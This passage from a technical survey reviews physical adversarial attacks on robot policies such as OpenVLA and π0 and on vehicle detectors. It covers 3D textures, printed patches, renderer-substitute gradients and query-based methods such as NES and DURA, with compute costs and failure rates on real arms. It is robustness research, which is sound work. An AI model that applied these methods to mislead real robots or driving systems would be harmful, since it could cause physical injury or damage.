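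They also tried to destroy the pattern before it reached the policy by applying simple filters to each camera image: JPEG compression, added noise, blurring and a reduction in the number of colours. About 87 per cent of trials still failed. This is unsurprising because such filters mainly remove fine detail, while the vertex colours form broad areas and the optimisation had already included blur and changes of brightness. Changing the model may work better than filtering its input. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) retrain only the part of a VLA that processes images, so that a printed patch draws less of its attention away from the task. Their defence adds no computation when the robot runs, but they developed it against flat patches.

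Chen and colleagues then used textures built on one model to attack another. The table shows the average failure rates across the four suites, in per cent, next to the rate from a texture built on the victim model.

| Built on | Used against | No attack | Transferred texture | Victim's own texture |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 66.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | 24.1 | 73.7 | 88.1 |
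| π0 | π0.5 | 2.8 | 54.8 | 69.3 |
| π0.5 | π0 | 4.6 | 60.6 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 4.6 | 39.7 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 2.8 | 32.1 | 69.3 |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 24.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 |
| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.7 | 76.0 |

The textures lost only 9 to 15 percentage points of effectiveness when transferred between closely related models, so an attacker with the published version of a model could do considerable harm to a retrained one. They lost much more when transferred between the two model families, but still caused many failures.

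*UniTexture* found almost no transfer from OpenVLA to π0.5, which failed in 3 to 8 per cent of trials with the textures and 1 to 3 per cent without an attack. The two studies used different losses, and *UniTexture* required each texture to work on ten tasks, so the 32.1 per cent that Chen and colleagues report may depend on details of their method.

### One texture for ten tasks

According to *UniTexture*, Chen and colleagues optimised a separate texture for each task. *UniTexture* instead optimised one texture for a plate or a bowl across all ten tasks of a suite, each with its own instruction. The aim was to make the arm move upwards.

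Across OpenVLA and π0.5, the average success rate fell from 90.0 to 48.4 per cent. The resulting failure rate of 51.6 per cent is lower than Tex3D's for either model. This is what one would expect if sharing a texture makes it less effective, but other differences between the experiments may also contribute.

The two models failed for different reasons. Textures aimed at π0.5 pushed its arm upwards on average in every test, as intended. With a repainted bowl in the Spatial suite, OpenVLA failed in 75 per cent of trials, but its movements shifted slightly downwards on average, so the texture disrupted the model without giving the attacker control of it.

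Random noise on the same bowl made OpenVLA fail in 47 per cent of trials, compared with 23 per cent for the original texture drawn by the same renderer. Nearly half of the rise in failures under attack could therefore come from OpenVLA's weakness to any strange-looking bowl. The noise had a much larger effect here than in Chen and colleagues' test, so a small effect in one experiment does not guarantee a small effect on every object. For π0.5, noise on the bowl made almost no difference.

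The failure rate depended heavily on the direction of the push. A repainted plate that pushed π0.5 upwards made 67 per cent of trials fail, compared with 9 per cent for one that pushed it downwards. Sideways, forward and backward pushes made 32 to 62 per cent fail. An arm has to descend to pick something up, so a downward push often matches the movement it was already going to make.

### What the rendering costs

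Chen and colleagues measured how much time they saved by making only the object differentiable. On an 80 GB A100 GPU, one update took about 7.2 seconds with their method and about 24.8 seconds when nvdiffrast rendered the whole scene. The policy does the same work either way, so the extra 17.6 seconds must come from rendering, which therefore takes up at least 71 per cent of the slower update. Even a fast rasteriser can account for most of an attack's computation time if it renders the whole scene.

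Rendering the whole scene in nvdiffrast took more computation but weakened the attack. The robot failed in 84.6 per cent of trials, compared with 88.1 per cent when only the object was rendered that way. Under the simple lighting that Chen and colleagues used, repainting a bowl does not change the light on the table, so making the table differentiable adds nothing to the bowl's gradient. The table also looks slightly different in nvdiffrast than in MuJoCo, which may explain why the attack became weaker.

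The total cost of a texture also depends on the number of updates. *RefCloth* (2026), which attacks VLAs with a patterned tablecloth, lists a training budget of 5,000 for its own rerun of Tex3D. If that means 5,000 updates, and each took as long as in the original experiments, the cost would be

object only: 5,000 × 7.2 / 3,600 = 10 hours

whole scene: 5,000 × 24.8 / 3,600 = 34 hours

At $1 per GPU-hour, the difference would be $24 per texture. These totals are only a guide, because the original experiments may have used a different number of updates.

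Optimizing a flat patch avoids the renderer but still requires running the policy, so it doesn't necessarily take less compute than optimizing a texture. According to the supplement, Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of 50 updates with six images each, or 600,000 images for one patch. At 84 milliseconds per image, the earlier estimate for a policy of OpenVLA's size, this would take 14 hours. *UniTexture* used 1,001 rounds of 50 updates with eight images each, or about 400,000 images. The policy alone would need about nine hours, and the renderer would add to that.

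An attacker without gradients can need much more compute. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent about a week on one A100 optimising the pattern on a small sphere, using the outputs of two VLAs.

### A camera that moves with the arm

Many arms carry a camera on the wrist, so their view of an object changes at every step, and the object can disappear from view. *Beyond the Patch* attacks such an arm in simulation. An 18-layer image network, much smaller than a VLA, controls the arm and learned by trial and error to reach for a can of soup. The attacker repaints a nearby mustard bottle.

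The loss rewards movements towards the bottle. One term measures the angle between the gripper's direction and the bottle, and another measures the distance from the gripper to the bottle. A third, with a small weight, shifts the network's attention from the can to the bottle. Leading the arm to the bottle also keeps the bottle in the camera's view, so the texture can keep influencing the arm.

With the full loss, the arm failed to reach the can in 81.8 per cent of trials. When the researchers instead pushed the action away from the correct one in any direction, only 15.2 per cent failed, because the arm recovered once the bottle had left the picture. For OpenVLA, which uses a fixed camera, Chen and colleagues found a difference of only 2.4 percentage points between forcing a chosen movement and causing any failure.

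A texture for a wrist camera also has to work at different distances. A bottle that is 128 pixels wide at 25 cm is only 40 pixels wide at 80 cm, where each pixel blends the colours of about ten close-up pixels. From far away the camera therefore captures only broad areas of colour and loses the fine detail it captures close up. If the attacker optimises for every distance at once, the gradients from different distances can conflict.

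*Beyond the Patch* therefore uses a coarse-to-fine schedule. In the first of five stages, most runs start far from the bottle, and the attack finds a broad pattern. Later stages gradually move the starting points closer and add fine detail. This need not disturb the broad pattern, because the detail averages out at a distance. If the order were reversed, the later stages would blur the detail produced by the earlier ones.

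The schedule gave a moderate improvement. Mixing all distances from the start made 75.4 per cent of trials fail, and going from close to far made 69.4 per cent fail. Even with the best schedule, the attack was weaker when the arm started close to the bottle. The failure rate was 97.6 per cent from 69 to 80 cm away and 65.6 per cent from 25 to 36 cm. One likely reason is that the texture has fewer steps to draw the arm off course.

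The researchers also compared a whole 3D object with a patch on the top of a thin box, using the same renderer and optimisation for both. When viewed from nearly straight above, the patch attracted the arm in 73 per cent of trials and the 3D object did so in 78 per cent. From the lowest angles, the patch succeeded in 10.6 per cent of trials and the object in 34.2 per cent. Much of the 3D object's advantage thus comes from views in which a flat patch looks very narrow.

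Optimising one texture took about 5 hours and 2.5 GB of memory on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The attack made 10,000 updates at about 1.5 seconds each. Every update reran the robot for ten steps in four scenes, so the positions used in the optimisation reflected the current texture. This was feasible partly because the policy is small. OpenVLA's weights alone would need more than five times as much memory.

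### Results on real arms

Wang and colleagues tested their UADA patch on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a fixed camera and tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They counted only tasks that the arm could do without the patch. With the patch, the arm failed in about 43 per cent of 100 trials, less than half the failure rate in simulation.

Chen and colleagues tested Tex3D on a Franka Panda, a common research arm, using 3D-printed objects, a single camera and 100 trials of each task. With the objects in different positions, the arm failed 66.8 to 67.6 per cent of trials when the objects had Tex3D textures. With flat patches made by the method of Wang and colleagues, it failed 40.8 to 50.8 per cent, which is close to the result on the UR10e. Patches optimised with EOT raised the failure rate to between 49.8 and 56.6 per cent, still at least 10 percentage points lower than with Tex3D.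 These are raw failure rates, so they may include trials that the arm would have failed with ordinary objects too.

*Beyond the Patch* tested a printed cube and a printed cylinder on a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm and a wrist camera, with 30 trials per object in each of two settings. Depending on the object and setting, the arm failed to reach its target in 60 to 77 per cent of trials, compared with 81 to 85 per cent in simulation. Across all 120 trials it failed 82 times, and in 71 of those it went to the adversarial object instead. Each physical-robot rate comes from only 30 trials, so it could be off by 15 percentage points or more. The task was simpler than those in LIBERO, because the gripper only had to come within 10 cm of the target.

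The attack on the Fetch often still worked when conditions changed. Failure rates were 50 to 57 per cent when something covered 40 to 70 per cent of the adversarial object, and 50 to 60 per cent when the researchers moved it during the task. Steady dim or bright light made little difference, but a monitor's changing light reduced the failure rate to 50 per cent.

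## What can an attacker do when the simulator gives no gradients?

Researchers who need realistic streets, weather and moving people usually use a game engine. CARLA, a driving simulator, and AirSim, a simulator for autonomous vehicles, both run on Unreal Engine. An attacker can repaint a car in either simulator and see the new image, but neither computes how the image would change with the paint. The attacker lacks only one factor in the chain rule, ∂I/∂T, the effect of the texture on the image.

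An attacker could estimate the missing gradients from many trial runs. Researchers have also found four ways to keep a backward pass without the simulator's gradients: pasting the adversarial pattern into already rendered images, training a network to imitate the renderer, optimising the pattern in a learned copy of the environment, and taking the image from one renderer and the gradient from another.

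Most of this research attacks object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in an image. The usual measure is average precision, which runs from 0 per cent, when the detector finds nothing correctly, to 100 per cent, when it finds every object without false alarms. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

### Pasting the pattern in afterwards

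The simulator draws a plain green rectangle where the adversarial patch will go. A program then finds the rectangle's corners in each rendered image, stretches the patch to fit, and replaces the green pixels with it. Stretching a flat image is easy to differentiate, so the attacker doesn't need a differentiable 3D renderer.

The scene's lighting does not affect the pasted pattern. A white square with a brightness of 0.9 keeps that brightness on a shaded wall, where the simulator might have drawn it at 0.2. The program can also misplace the pattern's corners. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALLUDE* that an error of a few pixels can change the patch's appearance from one frame to the next, which would not happen to a printed sheet. They argue that tests with pasted patches therefore overestimate the strength of attacks.

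Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how patches optimised by pasting them onto images perform once the simulator renders them. They optimised patches with unrestricted colours for 20 CARLA street scenes, then had CARLA render them as part of each scene. The detector's average precision was 38.73 per cent, compared with 43.29 per cent when an ordinary painting filled the same space. When they used CARLA's own images during the optimisation, with the same number of updates, average precision fell to zero.

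Wang and colleagues also pasted their patches for OpenVLA into the images, which may partly explain why the patches worked less well on a real arm than in simulation.

### Training a network to imitate the renderer

*CAMOU*, a 2019 method for hiding vehicles from detectors, trains one network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. Given a camouflage pattern, this clone predicts how confidently the detector would find the painted car. The clone is an ordinary network, so the attacker can differentiate it without needing gradients from the simulator or the detector.

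The attacker renders cars with various patterns, records the detector's scores and trains the clone to predict them. The attacker then searches for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. That pattern may be unlike any in the training data, so the prediction may be wrong. For example, if the clone predicts a score of 0.1 and the detector returns 0.8, the attacker adds that result to the training data, retrains the clone and searches again.

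Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, imitate only the renderer and differentiate the detector itself, because they argue that an attack through a clone of the detector is bound to be weaker. Their network looks at a picture of a car in one flat colour and computes four sets of colour adjustments for every pixel. It then applies these to a new texture by adding, subtracting and multiplying. In a simplified form, the new pixel is

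c = a × t + b

where t is the brightness of the new paint, a is the share of it that reaches the camera, and b is light that does not depend on the paint. In bright sun, a might be 0.8. On the windscreen it should be zero, because the attacker cannot paint the glass. Once the network has worked out a and b, the gradient with respect to the paint is simply a.

The network that imitates Unreal Engine captures shadows and transparent windows, which earlier differentiable renderers handled badly. But Suryanto and colleagues trained it only on flat colours, so it did not learn how Unreal Engine wraps a detailed pattern around a curved bonnet. A separate function places a repeating pattern according to the camera's position, and random shifts during optimisation allow for errors in the placement. The training pictures also show the car from 5 metres away, so the imitation may be less accurate at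 greater distances.

*RAUCA* (2024) collects simulator images in many kinds of weather. Its rendering network redraws the car with the new texture, and the program then adds the car to the simulator's background image.

*FCA* (2021), which proposes another camouflage method, states that *CAMOU* becomes less effective in complex physical scenes. This criticism and the one in *DTA* both come from papers proposing rival methods, but later tests of the *CAMOU* pattern, described below, also found it weak.

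### Optimising in a learned copy of the place

Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues replaced the whole scene with a neural radiance field. They fitted one to 1,800 images of a CARLA junction and another to 2,161 phone images of a room with a small race track. They optimised objects in the learned scene with 50 updates, then moved them to the original scene.

The table shows how far the car strayed from the centre of the road, summed over each drive in CARLA.

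| Route | No attack, in CARLA | Attack, in the learned scene | Same attack, in CARLA | Best of 50 random patterns, in CARLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| Right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 |
| Left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 |

The attack lost much of its strength when moved from one scene to the other, but it still had far more effect than random patterns. Assuming the car drives equally well in both scenes without an attack, about 45 per cent of the extra deviation remained on the straight route and about 30 per cent on the turns.

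Two choices probably made the move from the learned scene to CARLA easier. The researchers trained the driving policy partly on 60,000 images from the learned scene, so that it would not fail there just because the scene looked slightly different. An outside attacker could not retrain the victim this way. The researchers also inserted the altered objects into CARLA's finished images, using depth to decide which objects hid others. CARLA's sun and weather therefore never affected the new textures, and the test mainly measured errors in the background.

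In a harder test on the race track, the researchers digitally inserted the pattern into the images from a small car's camera, and the deviation rose from 48 to 248. When they showed the pattern on a real monitor beside the track, the deviation rose only to 76, with a standard deviation of 48, and the car left the track only occasionally. They suspect that the monitor changed how the pattern looked.

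The attack also lost its effect after the defenders trained the policy further on 24,000 images that included the altered objects. The policy's deviation in CARLA fell to between 1,250 and 1,419, close to the values without an attack. This test reused the old attacks, so new ones optimised against the retrained policy might still work.

### The image from one renderer, the gradient from another

The last substitute comes from research on defences. Some defences clean each image before the classifier receives it, using a step that has no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real cleaning step in the forward pass and replaces it with a similar, differentiable function in the backward pass. If cleaning barely changes the image, the replacement can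 be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. Of the nine defences examined, seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. BPDA and related techniques defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

A game engine can replace the cleaning step. *UnDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) pairs Unreal Engine with Mitsuba 3, and this system produced the sphere that changed only on the side facing the camera. Before the attack, a script reads the camera and object positions in every Unreal frame and writes a matching Mitsuba scene. It converts the coordinates because the two programs use different axes for up. The researchers can check the match by rendering the object in plain white.

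Each update then has five steps:

1. Unreal Engine renders the frames with the current texture, including the weather, shadows and people.
2. The detector processes these images, and the program computes the loss.
3. Backpropagation through the detector gives the gradient of the loss for every pixel of the Unreal images.
4. Mitsuba passes this gradient back through its matching scenes to the texels.
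5. The program updates the texture, for example with PGD, and loads it into Unreal Engine for the next round.

The calculation joins two factors from different programs:

∂L/∂T ≈ ∂L/∂I (at Unreal's image) · ∂I/∂T (from Mitsuba)

By contrast, when Chen and colleagues paired MuJoCo with nvdiffrast, the policy received nvdiffrast's picture of the object.

For CARLA, Xu and colleagues used a much simpler backward pass that models only the stretching of a flat patch into position, not the lighting. They add the difference between CARLA's image and the stretched patch to the stretched patch as a constant, so the detector receives exactly CARLA's image but the gradient flows only through the stretching. With colour changes of at most 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 levels, the detector's average precision fell to 33.20, 17.12 and 4.22 per cent. Even the pattern limited to 2 levels lowered precision more than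 the pasted pattern, which had no such limit.

The forward pass can also be physical. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues printed six pictures on a sheet of paper, photographed it with a phone, and computed the loss from the photograph. They then updated the digital pictures as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. After 12 rounds with a limit of 4 levels, the classifier labelled none of the six correctly, compared with three after an ordinary PGD attack with the same limit and five with no attack.

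This avoids modeling a printer or a camera, but each update requires a new print and photograph. The whole experiment took 113 of each. A texture attack with 5,000 updates would need 5,000 repainted mugs, unless the attacker could use a screen or a projector.

### When an approximate gradient is good enough

An attacker can use an approximate gradient, because each update only has to make the texture somewhat more harmful. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that attacks with slightly wrong gradients still succeed over many updates, though they often take more updates than attacks with exact gradients.

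Errors in the gradient's size do not affect PGD, which uses only the sign. Xu and colleagues state that the sign is always correct, because brightening a point in the digital picture also brightens it in the photograph. That is plausible when each point of the pattern matches one pixel in one image, but it can fail when the attacker sums gradients from several frames.

Suppose a car drives away through fog, and one texel on its door appears in two frames. In the near frame, a change in the texel changes the pixel by 0.8 times as much. In the far frame, the fog reduces the factor to 0.2. Mitsuba's scene has no fog, so it uses 0.8 both times. If the loss gradient at the pixel is −1 in the near frame and +2 in the far one, the totals are

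correct: −1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.4

approximate: −1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8 = +0.8

An attacker who wants a higher loss should darken the texel, but the approximate gradient leads them to brighten it.

Errors in position can also reverse an update. If the two cameras are misaligned by one texel, each texel receives its neighbour's gradient. This hardly matters for a broad patch of colour, but in a fine chequered pattern the neighbour's gradient often points the opposite way. Xu and colleagues suspect that imperfect cropping of their photographs is one reason their printed attack was weaker than a purely digital one. An object that hides part of the car in Unreal but is missing from the Mitsuba scene causes a similar error, because the gradient from the object's pixels goes to the paint behind it.

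The forward image has to be exact because it gives the attacker the true loss for the current texture, so every update starts from what the victim would really receive. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

That result matters for *ALLUDE*, a successor to *UnDREAM*. According to its supplement, *ALLUDE* computes both the loss and the gradient from Mitsuba's image, then loads the texture into Unreal Engine. Differences between the two renderers may therefore have caused some of its failed attacks.

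Poor gradients often leave recognisable signs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner advise suspecting them when an attack with an unlimited budget still fails, when a larger budget does not help, or when a single large step works better than many small ones. The pasted patches in CARLA show the first sign, since they barely affected the detector even with no limit on colour.

### Results against detectors

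*UnDREAM* and *ALLUDE* measure whether a detector finds an object, and neither lets the detector control a robot. A robot can still find an object that its detector misses in most views, as the navigation tests with the television monitor showed.

*UnDREAM* tested the detector DETR on a person walking in a park. When the attacks could use any colour, average precision fell from 100 to 6.9 per cent with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and to 14.3 per cent with ordinary PGD. With changes limited to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still very visible, the figures were 33.7 and 29.5 per cent respectively. The test was probably small, because the accuracies under attack in a related classification test were 9.5, 23.8 and 28.5 per cent, which match 2, 5 and 6 correct frames out of 21.

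*ALLUDE* covers many more conditions, with ten objects, nine kinds of weather, five camera paths, three detectors and four optimisers. It tests a balanced sample of 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations. In 14 of these, the detector missed the object even without an attack, so counting every missed object as a success would have wrongly credited the attack with all 14. In 40 of the other 86, the attack reduced average precision to below 50 per cent.

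The attack's success depended most on the object. It succeeded in all eight cases with a traffic light and in eight of ten with a bus, but in only one of ten with a pedestrian and none of ten with a fire hydrant. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise people and hydrants mainly by their outline, which recolouring does not alter. With the pedestrian, the attack was also limited to recolouring the clothes.

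The camera path came second. The attack succeeded in 78 per cent of cases with a raised, fixed camera, 65 per cent with a tight orbit, 45 per cent with a wide orbit, 41 per cent with a fixed camera in front, and 20 per cent with a flyover. Both orbits gave higher rates than the fixed camera in front, so a moving camera did not always make the attack harder. However, each rate comes from fewer than about 20 cases.

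Weather made no significant difference in this sample, but the attacker had optimised every texture for the weather in which it was tested. A texture painted on a car has to work in any weather, so the researchers also tested fixed textures on one car, against DETR. The table gives average precision in per cent, and lower figures mean a stronger attack. The weather tests used the raised, fixed camera, and the tests with other camera paths were set at noon in clear weather.

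| Condition | Original paint | Random noise | *CAMOU* | *FCA* | *RAUCA* | *ALLUDE* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear noon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Dusk | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light rain | 100 | 53 | 43 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium rain | 100 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light fog | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
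| Medium fog | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy fog | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed camera in front | 100 | 96 | 100 | 53 | 20 | 33 |
| Flyover | 89 | 64 | 76 | 82 | 55 | 78 |
| Tight orbit | 94 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 59 | 76 |
| Wide orbit | 100 | 95 | 97 | 86 | 49 | 95 |

The weather results only partly support Phute and colleagues' conclusion that every attack degrades under changing conditions. *RAUCA* worked in all nine kinds of weather. *CAMOU* and *FCA* already failed at clear noon, so bad weather cannot explain their failure. Their developers optimised them against other detectors, and the patterns may not carry over well to DETR.

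Many of the zeros are also weak evidence of a successful attack, because random noise alone reduced average precision to 10 per cent or less at dusk, at night and in medium or heavy rain. The best comparisons come from clear noon and from light and medium fog, where noise had no effect. *RAUCA* and the *ALLUDE* texture hid the car completely in all three conditions, *FCA* worked only in the fog, and *CAMOU* worked in none.

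Moving cameras weakened the successful textures much more than weather did. *RAUCA* was the only texture that beat random noise on all three moving-camera paths, and even then the detector often found the car. The *ALLUDE* texture did no better than noise on any path. The researchers had optimised it for a single fixed viewpoint, with no limit on the colours.

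## How does an attack work from the robot's outputs alone, and how many queries does it need?

A query attack needs only finished images from the renderer, so it works with any simulator, including MuJoCo and Unreal Engine. But without gradients, the attacker needs many attempts.

For an attacker who can send images to the policy, a query is one edited image and the action the policy returns, which takes a fraction of a second. An attacker who can only watch the robot needs a complete trial of the task for each query, which may take half a minute and might reveal only whether the robot succeeded.

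### One colour value at a time

The simplest method, finite differences, tests each colour value separately. In the central version, the attacker raises a value t by a small amount σ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

∂L/∂t ≈ [ L(t + σ) − L(t − σ) ] / 2σ

Suppose the loss is 2.03 when the value is 0.51 and 1.99 when it is 0.49. The estimated gradient is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2.

A colour texture of 64 by 64 texels has 12,288 values, so at two trials per value, one gradient takes 24,576 trials. At 30 seconds per robot trial, that takes 8.5 days, not counting the time to repaint the object. An attack with 100 updates would take more than two years. Forward differences, which compare each raised value with the unchanged texture, need only 12,289 trials but are less accurate.

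Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used central differences against policies trained by trial and error. Their images had 84 by 84 values, so each gradient took 14,112 queries, two per value. To use fewer queries, they assumed that values with large gradients tend to be next to each other. Their method tests a random sample of values, then the neighbours of those with large gradients, and repeats.

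In a driving simulator, the agent scored 571 points over 500 frames without an attack and 12 when the attacker used full finite differences. The adaptive method lowered the score to 43 with about 3,500 queries per frame, but only to 221 with about 1,200. A white-box attack with the same limit on colour changes lowered it to 6.

To avoid a new estimate for every frame, Pan and colleagues also computed a single change from 12 of the first 60 frames and added it to all later ones. This took about 5,900 queries for each of the 12 frames, or 71,000 in total, and lowered the score to 29.

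They then printed a patch for a small Anki Vector robot that had learned to drive around without hitting walls. With the patch straight ahead, the query attack succeeded from 50 per cent of 50 viewing angles, compared with 55 per cent for the white-box attack. With the patch slightly to one side, above or below, the success rates were 29 to 38 per cent for the query attack and 33 to 48 per cent for the white-box attack.

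### All the values at once

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change every value in each query. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list of 12,288 random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker tests the texture T after a small step along u and after the same step backwards, then repeats this for K directions and computes

ĝ = (1/K) · Σ [ L(T + σuᵢ) − L(T − σuᵢ) ] / 2σ · uᵢ

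Directions that change the loss a lot receive a large weight in the sum, and directions that don't affect it drop out.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced NES to attacks on image classifiers. It derives NES by treating each tested image as a random draw from a distribution centred on the current image, then calculating how the average loss changes as the centre moves. That rate of change is the average of L(T + σu) · u / σ, which is the score-function estimator. Testing both u and −u makes the estimate less noisy.

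A common measure of how closely the estimate ĝ points along the true gradient g is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. For small σ, each term of the sum is (g·u)u. The average of these terms over all possible directions u is g, so the average of g·ĝ is |g|².

The estimate is usually much longer than g, because each term also contains random movement in all the other dimensions. An identity in Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, implies that the squared length of one term averages (d + 2)|g|² in d dimensions. When the attacker averages K terms, the squared length contains K products of a term with itself and K(K − 1) products of two different terms, which average |g|² each:

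average of |ĝ|² = [ K(d + 2) + K(K − 1) ] · |g|² / K² = (K + d + 1) · |g|² / K

Dividing |g|² by the two lengths gives

alignment ≈ √( K / (K + d + 1) )

With 50 directions and 12,288 dimensions, the alignment is √(50 / 12,339) = 0.064. The estimate takes 100 trials, or 50 minutes at 30 seconds each, but is almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

### What a poor direction costs

Suppose the attacker takes a step of length s in a direction with alignment c. The loss rises by about c|g|s, minus a penalty of ½Hs², where H measures how sharply the loss curves. The best step length is c|g|/H, and the resulting gain is c²|g|²/2H. The gain depends on the square of the alignment, so a step based on 50 directions achieves only 0.0041 times as much as an exact one. The attacker needs 247 such steps to make the same progress. For any K, the number of queries is

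2K × (K + d + 1) / K = 2(K + d + 1)

For K = 50 this comes to 24,678 queries, slightly more than the 24,576 for central differences. Random directions let the attacker start moving sooner, but under these assumptions they don't reduce the total. Berahas and colleagues likewise conclude that a method using only two evaluations per step needs d times as many steps, each d times smaller.

A white-box attacker makes the same progress with one forward and one backward pass. By the earlier estimate for a policy of OpenVLA's size, that takes about 84 milliseconds per image, while 24,678 forward passes would take 17 minutes, about 12,000 times as long.

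Real attacks often need fewer trials than this calculation suggests, because the attacker only has to cause a mistake. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a random 20 per cent of an image's values the correct sign of the gradient and the rest random signs. One step in that direction fooled a classifier on more than 60 per cent of images. For the small texture, an estimate of similar quality would take roughly 500 directions, or 1,000 trials. Those trials would still take more than eight hours on a robot for a single step, and a texture usually needs many steps.

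The attacker can also reuse earlier gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues found that successive gradients in an attack had an alignment of about 0.9, so the previous estimate is a good first guess for the next one. Their method uses this and the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, plain NES failed on 22.2 per cent of images and needed an average of 1,735 queries for the rest. Their method failed on 4.6 per cent and needed an average of 1,117 queries for the rest.

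### Fewer numbers to search

Suppose the attacker paints the texture as an 8 by 8 grid of plain tiles. The search then has 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 values, and 50 directions give an alignment of

√( 50 / (50 + 192 + 1) ) = 0.45

Full central differences would take 384 trials, or 3.2 hours instead of 8.5 days.

However, 0.45 is the alignment with only the part of the gradient that coarse tiles can represent. If the full gradient had no spatial pattern, the tiles would capture √(192 / 12,288) = 0.125 of its length, and the alignment with the full gradient would be about 0.45 × 0.125 = 0.057, slightly worse than without tiles. If the tiles captured half of its length, the alignment would be 0.23, more than three times as good as without tiles. A smaller search space therefore helps only if it contains the patterns that affect the policy. Chen and colleagues' result with vertex colours suggests that broad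 patterns affect VLAs.

The same trade-off applies to an attacker who sees only a classifier's final decision. *QEBA* (2020) proves that B queries in a space of m dimensions give an expected alignment of at most c√(B/m), where c lies between 0.64 and 1. Cutting m by a factor of 100 raises this limit about tenfold.

### DURA: searching among natural-looking pictures

DURA, the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, restricts the search with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The model works on a latent, a compressed description of the picture that a decoder turns into pixels. Most changes to a latent produce another plausible picture rather than the speckle that random changes to pixels usually produce.

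DURA starts with an ordinary picture, converts it to a latent and adds noise up to the halfway point of the diffusion process. It then removes the noise using a setting of 200 steps. Each step has three parts:

1. The program mixes the current latent with the latent that the original picture would have at this stage, giving the original a weight of 0.2. This keeps the patch from drifting too far from a natural picture.
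2. The diffusion model removes a little noise.
3. The program moves the latent in the direction that brings the robot's action closer to the attacker's target, such as standing still.

The white-box and output-only versions differ only in how they find the direction for the third part. The white-box version backpropagates from the policy through the decoder to the latent. The output-only version makes K noisy copies of the latent, decodes each into a patch, pastes it into stored camera images and asks the policy for its actions. The loss is the squared distance between these actions and the target, with a weight of 1 for changes of position, 0.5 for rotation and 0.2 for the gripper. The direction is then

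g = (1/K) · Σ (Lₖ − b) · √α / √(1 − α) · εₖ

where Lₖ is the loss of copy k, εₖ is the random noise in that copy and α sets how much noise the copies contain. The constant b reduces the variance. If two copies have losses of 10.2 and 9.8, subtracting b = 10 leaves +0.2 and −0.2, so the update moves away from the noise in the first copy and towards the noise in the second. Without b, the common value of 10 would swamp the difference whenever the random noise did not cancel.

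This is the score-function estimator again, so DURA's estimator is closely related to NES. The main difference is the space it searches. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tests this by comparing DURA with an NES version of Wang and colleagues' targeted attack, which adjusts the patch's pixels directly and uses the same number of queries. The table gives OpenVLA's task failure rate in simulation, in per cent.

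| LIBERO suite | No patch | Ordinary patch | NES on pixels | DURA, outputs only | DURA, white-box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | 15.3 | 27.0 | 43.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Object | 11.6 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Long | 46.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 23.5 | 39.5 | 42.3 | 86.0 | 100.0 |

The study counts every failed trial as a successful attack, so its results need to be compared with baseline failure rates. On average, DURA's output-only version raised the failure rate by 62.5 percentage points compared with no patch and by 46.5 points compared with an ordinary patch. Compared with an ordinary patch, the white-box version raised it by 60.5 points and the NES attack by only 2.8, so the NES optimisation achieved almost nothing. In the Long suite, where two thirds of trials already failed with an ordinary patch, the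 output-only version added only 13 points.

A second set of results, labelled "Physical", also comes from simulation. The attacker built the patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tested them on the versions trained for LIBERO. The white-box patches still made every trial fail, while the output-only patches made 79.3 per cent fail and the NES patches 39.3 per cent. This test is harder in one respect, because the attacker had not queried the model that controlled the robot.

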